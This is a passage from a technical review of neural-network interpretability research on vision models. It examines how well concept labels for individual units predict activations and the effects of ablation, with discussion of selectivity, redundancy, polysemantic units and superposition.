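| Share of top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Average of recall and specificity | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The third row applies to work on both sides of the argument. It is the balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues reported for their airplane unit. Informedness, the score that made the butterfly unit look bad, is twice this average minus one, so it can also fail to reveal an overly narrow label, again because the concept is rare. If someone relabelled half of the monarchs as "not a monarch", the unit would gain some 600 false alarms among 720,000 images, which would hardly change its specificity, and its recall on the remaining monarchs would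 stay about the same.

Correlation, the score that did best, requires knowing whether the concept is in each image. Having three paid raters check one label for one unit on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced this to 72 cents. They used a model that matches images with text to predict which images would most influence the correlation, showed raters mostly those images, and weighted the answers to correct the resulting bias. Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and raters see images at random, that error rate produces about 15 wrong sightings for every right one. To correct for this, they combined each image's ratings with a prior estimate of how likely it was to contain the concept.

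The study covered 100 units in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, which isn't convolutional. Five methods labelled the units, and two raters judged each of 90 images per label. The average correlation between label and activation ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the method, the network and the prior. The linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng did best, even when cut down to a single concept, and CLIP-Dissect came second. Methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute partly to labels that fit only the highest activations. Network Dissection did not get past an earlier automated round, where its labels had correlations of 0.12 in ResNet-50 and 0.03 in the transformer, probably because its list of concepts lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish.

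A correlation of 0.24 means that the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. But the imaginary 90/90 detector would not score highly either. If $\pi$ is the share of images that show the concept and $q$ the share that activate the unit, the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables is

$$\phi = J\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

For a concept as rare as the monarch this gives 0.11, and for a concept present in 1% of images it gives 0.26. The measured correlations are thus compatible with units that respond to most instances of their concept, and also with much worse units. But they are too low for the typical unit's label to describe most of its activity.

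The labels that LINE produces score very differently on the two measures. A picture generated from one of them activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph 95% of the time on average, while the average correlation over all photographs is 0.05. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the first score fails the sanity checks. The second depends on details of the method, since they measured 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect labels in ResNet-50 and Oikarinen and colleagues measured 0.19 in their automated round. Only comparisons within one study are therefore very informative.

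### From the image to the unit, and no further

Ablating a unit sets its activation to zero, so it can't change the network's answer to an image for which the unit is already at zero. For unit 1199, that covers 596,734 of the photographs, including 72 of the monarchs. For the other 125,000 or so, the size and direction of the change depend on the weights that lead out of the unit. None of these scores takes those weights into account, because the tests cover only the path from image to unit.

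## What happened to each class when labelled units were removed

Researchers test how a unit affects the network's answers by removing it and checking which photographs the network now gets wrong. Two papers from 2018 did this, and both results hold, though they seemed to contradict each other. The first paper averaged the damage over all classes and found that units tuned to one class mattered no more than other units. The second looked at each class separately and found that removing a single unit could lower accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points.

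### Damage averaged over all classes

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They measured how selective each unit was for the class that activated it most, and compared this with how much the network's loss on test images rose after the unit was ablated.

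A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 (0 means no relation, 1 means identical rankings), and many highly selective units did almost no harm when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relation in later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

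Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying a network through such units may be misleading. Their evidence for harm was indirect. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and also made their units less selective, but the lower selectivity may not have caused the robustness.

They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features, and the two can differ a lot. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals. A unit that responded equally to all six and never to the four kinds of vehicle would fully deserve the label "animal", but its class selectivity would be only

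$$\frac{1 - 5/9}{1 + 5/9} \approx 0.29$$

### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations and recorded the accuracy of every class. Their best-known example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. The images that activate it most strongly show beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

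Every class has 200 test photographs, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the class accuracies, and the class accuracy drops must add up to

$$\sum_k \Delta_k = 365 \times 0.2 = 73$$

percentage points. Because of rounding, the overall drop could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the sum anything from 37 to 110. Youth hostels and bedrooms supply 38 of these points. In photographs, the network gave about 146 fewer correct answers out of 73,000, and 76 of those were in the two classes.

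The other 363 classes lost about 35 points in total, after subtracting gains from losses. Two more classes of rooms with beds might have lost 35 points together while nothing else changed, or 100 classes might have lost a point each while 65 gained one. In the first case, the label predicts nearly all of the damage. In the second, most of the changes are in classes the label wouldn't predict, although each change amounts to only two photographs. Zhou and colleagues call the effect on the other classes negligible, which is true of the average loss of about a tenth of a point per class, but that average would be the same in both cases. They left out the slight gains in a few classes because they found no meaning in them.

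Other units gave similar results. Removing one whose top images show waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while no unit in the three layers shown lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Chance can't fully explain the large drops in single classes. The worst-hit of 365 classes would show some loss even if an edit's effects were scattered at random, but ablating random mixtures of the units did less damage to the worst-hit class.

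These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on only two of the 365 classes, overall accuracy falls by 40/365, or 0.11 points. It falls by 0.5 points if removing a unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, so the average makes this second unit look more than four times as important, although no class depends on it much. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern across the layer, where removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less but accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

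Their published correlations treat a fall in accuracy as negative. The positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop therefore means that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, and the negative correlation between selectivity and the largest class drop means that removing them does more damage to the worst-affected class. Both signs are reversed for $\Delta_k$, which counts a loss as positive.

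A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept followed the same pattern, but it was less strongly linked to the largest class drop than class selectivity was. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes. This seems plausible, since a concept such as "bed" appears in several kinds of room.

### Predicting which class suffers most

A useful label should also indicate which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet five times from different random starting weights and recorded, for each unit in the last convolutional layer, which class lost the most accuracy when they removed it. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict this class from the unit's IoU with every concept on the list. After training on the units of three networks, the classifier was correct for 38.67%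 of the units in the other two.

This success rate doesn't apply to concept labels, because a label is one name, whereas the classifier had about 1,200 scores for each unit, including those that Network Dissection discards. The classifier also learned from hundreds of units whose worst-hit class was known. It could have learned that removing units with a certain mixture of scores harms recognition of youth hostels, even if nobody would have guessed this from the label "bed". The result does show that a unit's concept scores help predict the damage from removing it, and that this relationship transfers between networks trained on the same photographs.

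The 38.67% success rate should be compared with the rate from always naming the class that is most often the worst-hit, which Zhou and colleagues don't give. Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, but this is too easy to beat, since some classes may be fragile and come out worst for many different units. If one class were the worst-hit for a tenth of all units, naming it every time would be right 10% of the time.

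Other features of the test made it hard. Three networks with 256 units each provide 768 training examples, or about two per class, so the training data probably lacked some of the classes the classifier needed to name. Only one answer per unit counted as correct, so "bedroom" would have been wrong for the bed unit because youth hostels lost more.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the classifier on two measures that compare units with classes directly. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of units, given that two networks have 512 units in this layer.

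| Scores given to the classifier | Correct | Units out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with every concept | 38.67% | 198 |
| Correlation with the predicted probability of every class | 38.28% | 196 |
| Selectivity for every class | 38.08% | 195 |
| Average of the three predictions | 39.06% | 200 |

Concept scores did better than the class measures by two or three units, which is too few to matter. The more interesting result is that they did as well as the class measures, but the list of concepts includes scenes, so some concept scores are nearly class scores.

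A direct test would ask people to predict the affected classes from the labels alone, then compare their lists with the measured drops. Even the class that best matches a unit's label is an unreliable guide to which class will suffer. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the class that suffered was not always the one for which the unit was selective.

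### Four units and a ski resort

To find the units that a class depends on, Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 in turn and ranked them by how much each removal hurt recognition of ski resorts in training images. The top four were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, which all suit a ski resort. On photographs not used for the ranking, removing these four together lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

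The ski resort figures and the all-class figures are on different scales. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues report balanced accuracy at telling the class from all others. The all-class figures are the share of images for which the network picks the right scene out of 365, where random guessing would score 0.27%. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the three balanced accuracies imply that it recognised about 63%, then 28%, then 7% of the ski resorts.

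More than half of the net loss in accuracy fell on classes other than ski resorts. The test set has 100 photographs per class, or 36,500 in all, so a drop of 0.7 points means about 256 fewer photographs classified correctly (219 to 292 with rounding), and at most 100 of those can be ski resorts. Many of the other losses may be in snowy or mountainous scenes, in which case the labels would predict them too, but the overall figure doesn't show which classes were affected.

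Recognition of the other classes also depended on a small share of the layer's units. After Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%. When they instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points on average.

Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused and only then looked at the labels, so the results don't show that labels predict damage. The results would be the same if the layer had ten more units labelled "snow" or "tree" whose removal made no difference to ski resorts. The labels also fit other classes, since houses and trees are just as likely to belong in a village or a farm. To test the prediction, one would have to select units by their labels, remove them, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of units with other labels.

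Bau and colleagues tested labelled units in an image generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them. They removed the 20 units whose activations best matched trees in generated pictures of churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls that trees had covered. This is good evidence for those labels, but they describe the generator's output, which is what the edit changes, whereas a classifier's labels describe its input.

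The units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have the highest IoU. The units whose labels fit best may therefore be the ones whose removal affects the most classes, and those classes are hard to list fully beforehand. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing units with a higher IoU reduced overall accuracy less. The two results may both be correct, since the networks and the measures of importance differ.

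### When removing a unit changes nothing

Redundancy among units can hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose that, for a photograph of a bedroom, the logit for "bedroom" is 5 higher than that of the runner-up, "hotel room", and that each of two bed units contributes 3 to this lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 2, so the network still answers correctly. Removing both puts "bedroom" 1 behind, and the network answers incorrectly. Testing the units one at a time would make both seem useless, although the network answers correctly only if at least one remains.

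In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to the whole 2018 debate because much of it relied on removing single units. Their review of interpretability research reports that another 2018 study confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted the effect of removing it alone. But when the experimenters removed many units one after another, the results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

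*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures such redundancy in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, when a picture contradicts what the model has learned about the world. The study removes attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and none of them has a concept label. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the answer the model had learned to expect. In 85.5% of the examples where removing the whole group changed the answer, removing any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the amount of redundancy differed greatly between the two models.

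Removing a single head still reduced the expected answer's logit lead by 0.2 to 1.7, even when the answer stayed the same. Measuring logits as well as accuracy would also reveal each bed unit's contribution in the example above. A small logit change is weak evidence that a unit matters in practice, but it distinguishes a unit with a backup from one that later layers ignore.

The other way to deal with redundancy is to remove units in groups. Zhou and colleagues did this for each class, at each step removing the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. As in the ski resort example, they selected the units by the damage their removal did. The result therefore shows that a class depends on a small group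 of units, but not that the units' labels would identify the group.

Training affects how much the units can substitute for one another. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, which switched off a random half of the layer's units in each training step, so the network could no longer depend on any one of them. Removing a single unit then did far less damage to the worst-hit class than in the original network. The layer also had far fewer units that matched a concept.

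Researchers can blame any failed prediction on redundancy unless they test for it. If several units share the label "bed", they can remove all of them together. If accuracy on bedrooms still doesn't fall, the network can recognise bedrooms without any unit labelled "bed". It might be using other cues, such as wardrobes and curtains, or the information might be spread thinly across units with other labels, as happens in superposition.

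### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation altogether. They changed the training so that networks developed less selective units from the start, by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

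In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Even the weakest reward for selectivity tested in the ResNet18 lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong one lowered it to about 25%.

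A network could in principle avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective weighted combinations of units. These combinations also became less selective, so the training had reduced selectivity in general.

This is strong evidence that a network can classify images well without highly selective units, but much weaker evidence about what such units do in a network that has them. A network that developed these units may depend on them. Ablating the bed unit made Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet worse at recognizing youth hostels, whether or not a different AlexNet could have recognized them without such a unit.

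*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that the importance of selective units changes during training. In ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, these units appeared in the first few epochs (passes through the training images) and then became rarer. Removing single selective units showed that the network depended on them in this early phase. Suppressing selectivity early in training interfered with learning, but suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. The early result conflicts with the gains that Leavitt and Morcos obtained by penalising selectivity during training, which may be due to differences in networks and datasets. The 2023 findings also suggest that some selective units in a finished network are left over from an earlier stage. Removing such a unit could have little effect even if its label is accurate.

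### Selective units that are also strongly active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, based on how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how active they were overall. They then removed one group at a time and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

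In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, removing other groups mostly had little effect, while in MobileNetV2 very active groups were important more generally. The damage varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but removing a group from any layer lowered "junco", a small bird, by at most 60.

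These results may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found no relation. Hayne and colleagues measure selectivity as the difference $\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}$, whereas Morcos and colleagues divide that difference by the sum of the two means. If one unit has a mean activation of 10 on bookcases and 6 on other images, and another has 4 on bookcases and 0 on other images, the difference is 4 for both. The second unit responds only to bookcases, so its class selectivity is 1, compared with 0.25 for the first, but ablating the first removes two and a half times as much activation from bookcase photographs. Ranking units by class selectivity can therefore put weakly activated units at the top.

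The first unit is also active on other images, so removing it might harm many other classes. Hayne and colleagues measured the fall only for the class they had used to form the groups, so their results don't show how specific the damage was to that class. They also compared the damage with how well a simple classifier could recognise the class from each group's activations alone. The classifier did well with the groups most selective for the class, and also with groups that responded much more to other classes. Removing the groups that responded more to other classes had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so the network didn't need the information about the class that their activations contained.

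### Newer networks

Most of the class-by-class evidence comes from AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG-16. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), a study of single weights, still lists the two papers from 2018 among the three closest to its approach. Researchers have tested related questions on vision transformers but have not repeated the original comparison.

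Strong activation is a poor guide to importance in these networks too. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that removing neurons chosen for their activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2% in three of four settings and lowered it by 2.8% in the fourth. Removing neurons chosen for their influence on the output lowered it by 2.4% to 26.5%. The larger drops are expected, because the second method selects for something close to what the test measures, but the weak effect of removing the most active neurons is informative. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar result for the late layers of the transformer ViT-B, where activations carry more information about the class than in earlier layers, but the most active features are increasingly not the ones that drive the classification.

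Groups of units still matter a great deal in transformers. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing sets of connected units that represent a concept lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points across three transformers, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. The comparison shows that the chosen units are important, but not that removing them lowered accuracy only on images showing the concept.

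*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes the recent experiment closest in design to that of Zhou and colleagues, using an audio model. It silences neurons that are specific to certain classes and compares each class's accuracy with its accuracy when random neurons are silenced. On recordings of emotional speech, silencing the class-specific neurons mainly reduced accuracy on anger and happiness, while accuracy on other emotions changed little. On music, it improved accuracy on country and pop, possibly because the model had relied too heavily on those neurons and misclassified some songs as a result.

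## Polysemantic units: several unrelated concepts under one name

Editing a unit can do damage beyond the labelled concept, and one reason is that the label may cover only part of what activates the unit. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts, but most labelling methods give it a single name.

### A unit for cats and cars

The best-known example is 4e:55, unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A method that gives each unit only one label would probably label this one "cat", and someone relying on that label would ablate the unit and check the cat classes but not the car classes.

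Olah and colleagues use feature visualization to argue that the unit doesn't detect a single feature shared by cats and cars, such as a pair of round, shiny objects (a cat's eyes or a car's headlights). The images that excite the unit contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If a pair of round, shiny objects were enough, whiskers and fur would add nothing to the activation, and legs have no such pair. This is good evidence against the most obvious shared features, but it doesn't rule out a property that people have no word for. Anyone who proposes such a property could test it by making pictures that have it and show neither a cat nor a car.

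Units can also have varied top images without being polysemantic. Some units in InceptionV1 respond to dog heads facing either left or right. Over three layers, the network detects the two directions in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in these units. Such a unit is multifaceted, because it responds to different appearances of one concept. (Olah and colleagues use "multifaceted" more broadly, for any unit that responds to several cases, including polysemantic ones.) The label "dog head" covers both directions, so it predicts that damaging the unit will impair recognition of both.

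Polysemantic units also occur in other networks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit in the vision-language model LLaVA. The 50 images that activated it most strongly showed either people or brackets.

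### What ablating a cat-and-car unit does

Suppose a unit in the last layer before the class scores fires at 10 on cat faces and at 8 on car fronts. Its outgoing weights are 0.5 to the class "tabby", 0.4 to "sports car" and zero to every other class. These numbers are invented. The unit adds its activation times the weight to each logit:

| Photograph | Activation | Added to "tabby" | Added to "sports car" |
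|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Car front | 8 | 4 | 3.2 |

Setting the unit to zero lowers the "tabby" logit by 5 on cat photographs and the "sports car" logit by 3.2 on car photographs. The label "cat" predicts only the first drop, although the second is nearly two thirds as large.

The label can be an even worse predictor of changes in accuracy. Suppose "tabby" leads "Egyptian cat" by 6 on a typical cat photograph, and "sports car" leads "convertible" by 2 on a typical car photograph. After the ablation, "tabby" still leads by 1, but "sports car" trails by 1.2. Accuracy stays the same on tabbies and falls only on sports cars, which the label doesn't mention.

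In the second row of the table, the unit adds more to "tabby" than to "sports car", even though the photograph shows a car. This happens because the unit outputs a single number, regardless of what activated it, and later layers always multiply that number by the same weights. Other units have to supply the evidence that the picture shows a car and not a cat.

### Cars stored in dog units

Olah and colleagues traced how one such mixture arises. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 contains a unit that they regard as a pure car detector. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, although that layer could have had a pure car unit too. The network separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, which suggests that the mixture isn't just a failure to tell them apart.

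They call this superposition. A layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, so a feature is a pattern of activity across units. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ completely independent (perpendicular) patterns, but the number of almost independent patterns grows exponentially with $n$. For example, a car pattern spread evenly over $k$ dog units has an overlap (0 for independent patterns, 1 for identical ones) of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the pattern in which only one of those units is active. The overlap is 0.45 for five units and 0.1 for a hundred.

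The invented example can be changed to show why this works, and when it fails. Take five units that each fire at 10 on one breed of dog and have a weight of 1 to that breed's class. Each also fires at 1.6 on car fronts and has a weight of 0.4 to "sports car". Together they give "sports car" the same support on a car photograph as the cat-and-car unit did:

$$5 \times 1.6 \times 0.4 = 3.2$$

| Photograph | Beagle unit | Each of the other four units | "Beagle" logit | "Sports car" logit |
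|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Car front | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Car front with a small beagle | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The network classifies the first two photographs correctly, although no unit is reserved for cars. In the third, a small dog beside the car adds 3 to the beagle unit, and "beagle" narrowly wins. With a separate car unit, "sports car" would have won 3.2 to 3. The mistake occurs only when a dog and a car appear together. If such photographs are rare, the network loses little accuracy by sharing units and has more left for other features.

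Removing the beagle unit takes all 10 logits from "beagle" on beagle photographs, as the label predicts. On car photographs, it takes 0.64 from "sports car", a fifth of that class's support. The lead of "sports car" over "convertible" shrinks from 2 to 1.36, so the network still answers correctly. An experimenter who measured accuracy would see it fall on beagles but hardly at all on cars, and would conclude that the label had predicted the effect well. The loss would change the answer only on photographs where "sports car" had led by less than 0.64. But a unit may carry small shares of many features besides cars, and ablating it weakens all of them.

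Removing several units with the same label, a sensible check for redundancy, makes this worse. Removing all five dog units together also removes the entire car signal and leaves "sports car" 1.2 behind "convertible". The group ablation would then damage a class that no single ablation had noticeably affected.

Any claim that this happens in InceptionV1 is an inference from its weights. Olah and colleagues describe how the car signal enters the dog units but report no ablation of those units. Later layers might make little use of the car signal there, or get enough information about cars from elsewhere. For many units, the weights shown are also approximate, because they are the product of two successive convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues hold that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights, and removing the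 dog units would directly test their account of this circuit.

If the inference is right, individual weights are also hard to interpret. When a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings, and an experimenter can't change the connection for one pair without changing it for the rest.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, because a layer with fewer features than units might still store each feature in a weighted mixture of units. Bau and colleagues created such mixtures by randomly rotating AlexNet's units, and most of the distinct labels disappeared although no information was lost. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemantic units to this freedom to choose different mixtures, and adds that functions such as ReLU only partly encourage a network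 to keep one concept per unit. If the features are merely rotated, a second rotation could separate them completely, but under superposition there are more features than units, so no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

### Labels that combine concepts

To find out how common polysemantic units are, researchers need labels that can hold more than one concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts. For each unit, the search first keeps the ten single concepts with the highest IoU. It then extends each by one more concept and keeps the ten best formulas, repeating this step up to a limit of ten concepts per formula.

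| Unit | Best single concept (IoU) | Best formula with up to three concepts (IoU) | Mu and Andreas's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | fields of plants |
| 12 | dining room (0.042) | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape (0.072) | polysemantic: dining rooms, fire escapes, others |
| 14 | boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) | fences and horizontal lines |
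| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |

A reader who saw only the label "bookcase" for unit 21 would not expect that ablating the unit could also affect fire stations. Single labels can also be too narrow for units that aren't polysemantic. Unit 106 had the label "bullring", but the longer formulas show that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

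Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 40 of the units (31%, with a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 had a recognisable common theme, though for 28 of them the theme was clear from the images but not from the formula. One such formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas read as a detector of vertical rails, a concept missing from the annotations.

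The longer formulas raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable because allowing longer formulas gives the search more candidates. Even 0.099 is low. If the active region and the formula's region have equal areas, only about 18% of the active region lies on anything the formula names. The 31% figure could therefore miss concepts that the formulas leave out. It could also include chance matches, since an unrelated concept could fill any of the ten slots.

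The formulas also suggest that units with the same simple label often respond to different combinations of concepts. When each label was limited to one concept, ten units in the layer were labelled "bed" and fifteen "pool table". When formulas could include up to three concepts, 97% of the distinct formulas belonged to just one unit. Longer formulas have more ways to differ, so the 97% partly reflects small differences in fit. Still, an experimenter who removes all ten "bed" units may also remove ten different sets of other concepts.

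### An igloo in the corridor

Mu and Andreas then tested whether the extra concepts in a formula predict the network's mistakes. The layer they studied comes directly before the class scores, so the weight from a unit to a class measures how strongly the unit supports that class. They looked for units that strongly supported a class but whose formula included a concept unrelated to it, then pasted an example of that concept into a photograph.

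One unit that strongly supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's output from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting laundry machines into a forest path produced "viaduct", and pasting a cradle into a street produced "fire escape". The igloo example worked quite reliably across sizes and positions, unless the igloo was too small. The cradle example was less reliable.

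Mu and Andreas also gave the pictures to AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, all trained on the same scenes. The igloo did not have the same effect across these networks, so they treat its effect as a peculiarity of the ResNet-18. But turning the water in a swimming hole blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. That points to a bias in the training photographs, which probably show swimming holes with water of other colours.

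These tests provide evidence that labels based on images alone do not, because they test whether adding the concept changes the network's answer. If the unit's response to an igloo had no effect on the "clean room" score, it would not have produced the predicted mistake. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and give no success rate, and a pasted igloo changes the activations of many units, not only the one with the formula. To isolate that unit, one could ablate it and show the network the same picture again. If the answer returned to "corridor", the unit would have been necessary for the mistake. Mu and Andreas warn that explanations of single units can't establish a definite causal chain from input to decision.

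### Counting weaker activations too

Mu and Andreas, like Network Dissection, used only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 ResNet18 units by hand, using their three-concept formulas for all five activation ranges. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels in all its ranges were related, and about 85% of the units were polysemantic. Unit 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Unit 455 did not count as polysemantic because it responded to streets in every range, though in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose.

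The jump from 31% to 85% looks alarming, but much of it could come from looking five times instead of once. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing an unrelated concept, the share of units with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%$$

The close match is partly luck, because a unit's activation ranges are surely not independent and the formulas were shorter than Mu and Andreas's. Still, it shows that weaker activations need not be more mixed than strong ones to produce such a high count. La Rosa and colleagues also call the evaluation subjective and the numbers only an indication.

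Ablation removes weak activations as well as strong ones, so it makes sense to examine the full range first. However, the count gives every range equal weight, while the damage depends on how strong the activation is. If a unit fires at 10 on windmills and at 2 on closets, ablating it removes five times as much activation from the windmill photographs. Ablating many of the 85% may therefore affect concepts outside their labels, but too weakly to change many answers.

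### The Polysemanticity Index

Inspecting units by hand is slow, and different people may count differently. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose an automatic score. For each unit in two late layers of ResNet-50, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, turn each patch into a vector with CLIP, and divide the vectors into two to five groups. They then compute three numbers:

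- $S$ measures how well separated the groups are. It compares each patch's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group.
- $Q$ measures how closely the groups match the class labels of the photographs.
- $D$ measures how clearly each group matches one phrase on a list of 1,602, compared with the next-best phrase.

Each number is rescaled against values from randomised data, so that 0.5 means chance level and values near 1 mean a clear difference from chance. The index is the product of the three rescaled numbers, $\hat S \hat Q \hat D$, which is about 0.125 at chance level.

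A real unit scored higher than a randomised one 98.7% of the time in the later layer and 94.0% of the time in the earlier layer. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the later layer, but its table and introduction both give about 0.99.) Scores were also generally higher in the later layer. One of that layer's most polysemantic units had top patches that split almost evenly between column-like vertical structures and foliage.

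These figures do not give the share of units that are polysemantic, because beating randomised data only requires some structure. The definitions could also include units that are merely multifaceted. $D$ does not compare the groups with each other, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would score as well as one group of dogs and one of cars. Two breeds of dog could also score highly on $Q$, since they belong to different classes.

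The calibration of $S$ also has a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe the randomised data for this part as random rotations of the patch vectors. A rotation leaves all distances between vectors unchanged, and $S$ depends only on those distances, so the rotated data should score the same as the original. The procedure as described therefore can't produce the result they report, which is that $\hat S$ alone perfectly separates real units from randomised ones in the later layer.

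The rankings are not very stable either. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and changing the text model behind $D$ gave $D$ scores that correlated with the original scores at 0.21. Gupta and Kumar point out that the index, like most labels, also leaves out moderate activations.

Gupta and Kumar then tested the groups by replacing the image patch that most excited each of ten high-scoring units. A replacement from the same group raised the unit's activation by 0.15, relative to its typical range. Replacements from the unit's other group or from an unrelated unit lowered it. They take this as evidence that the groups are real causes of the activation.

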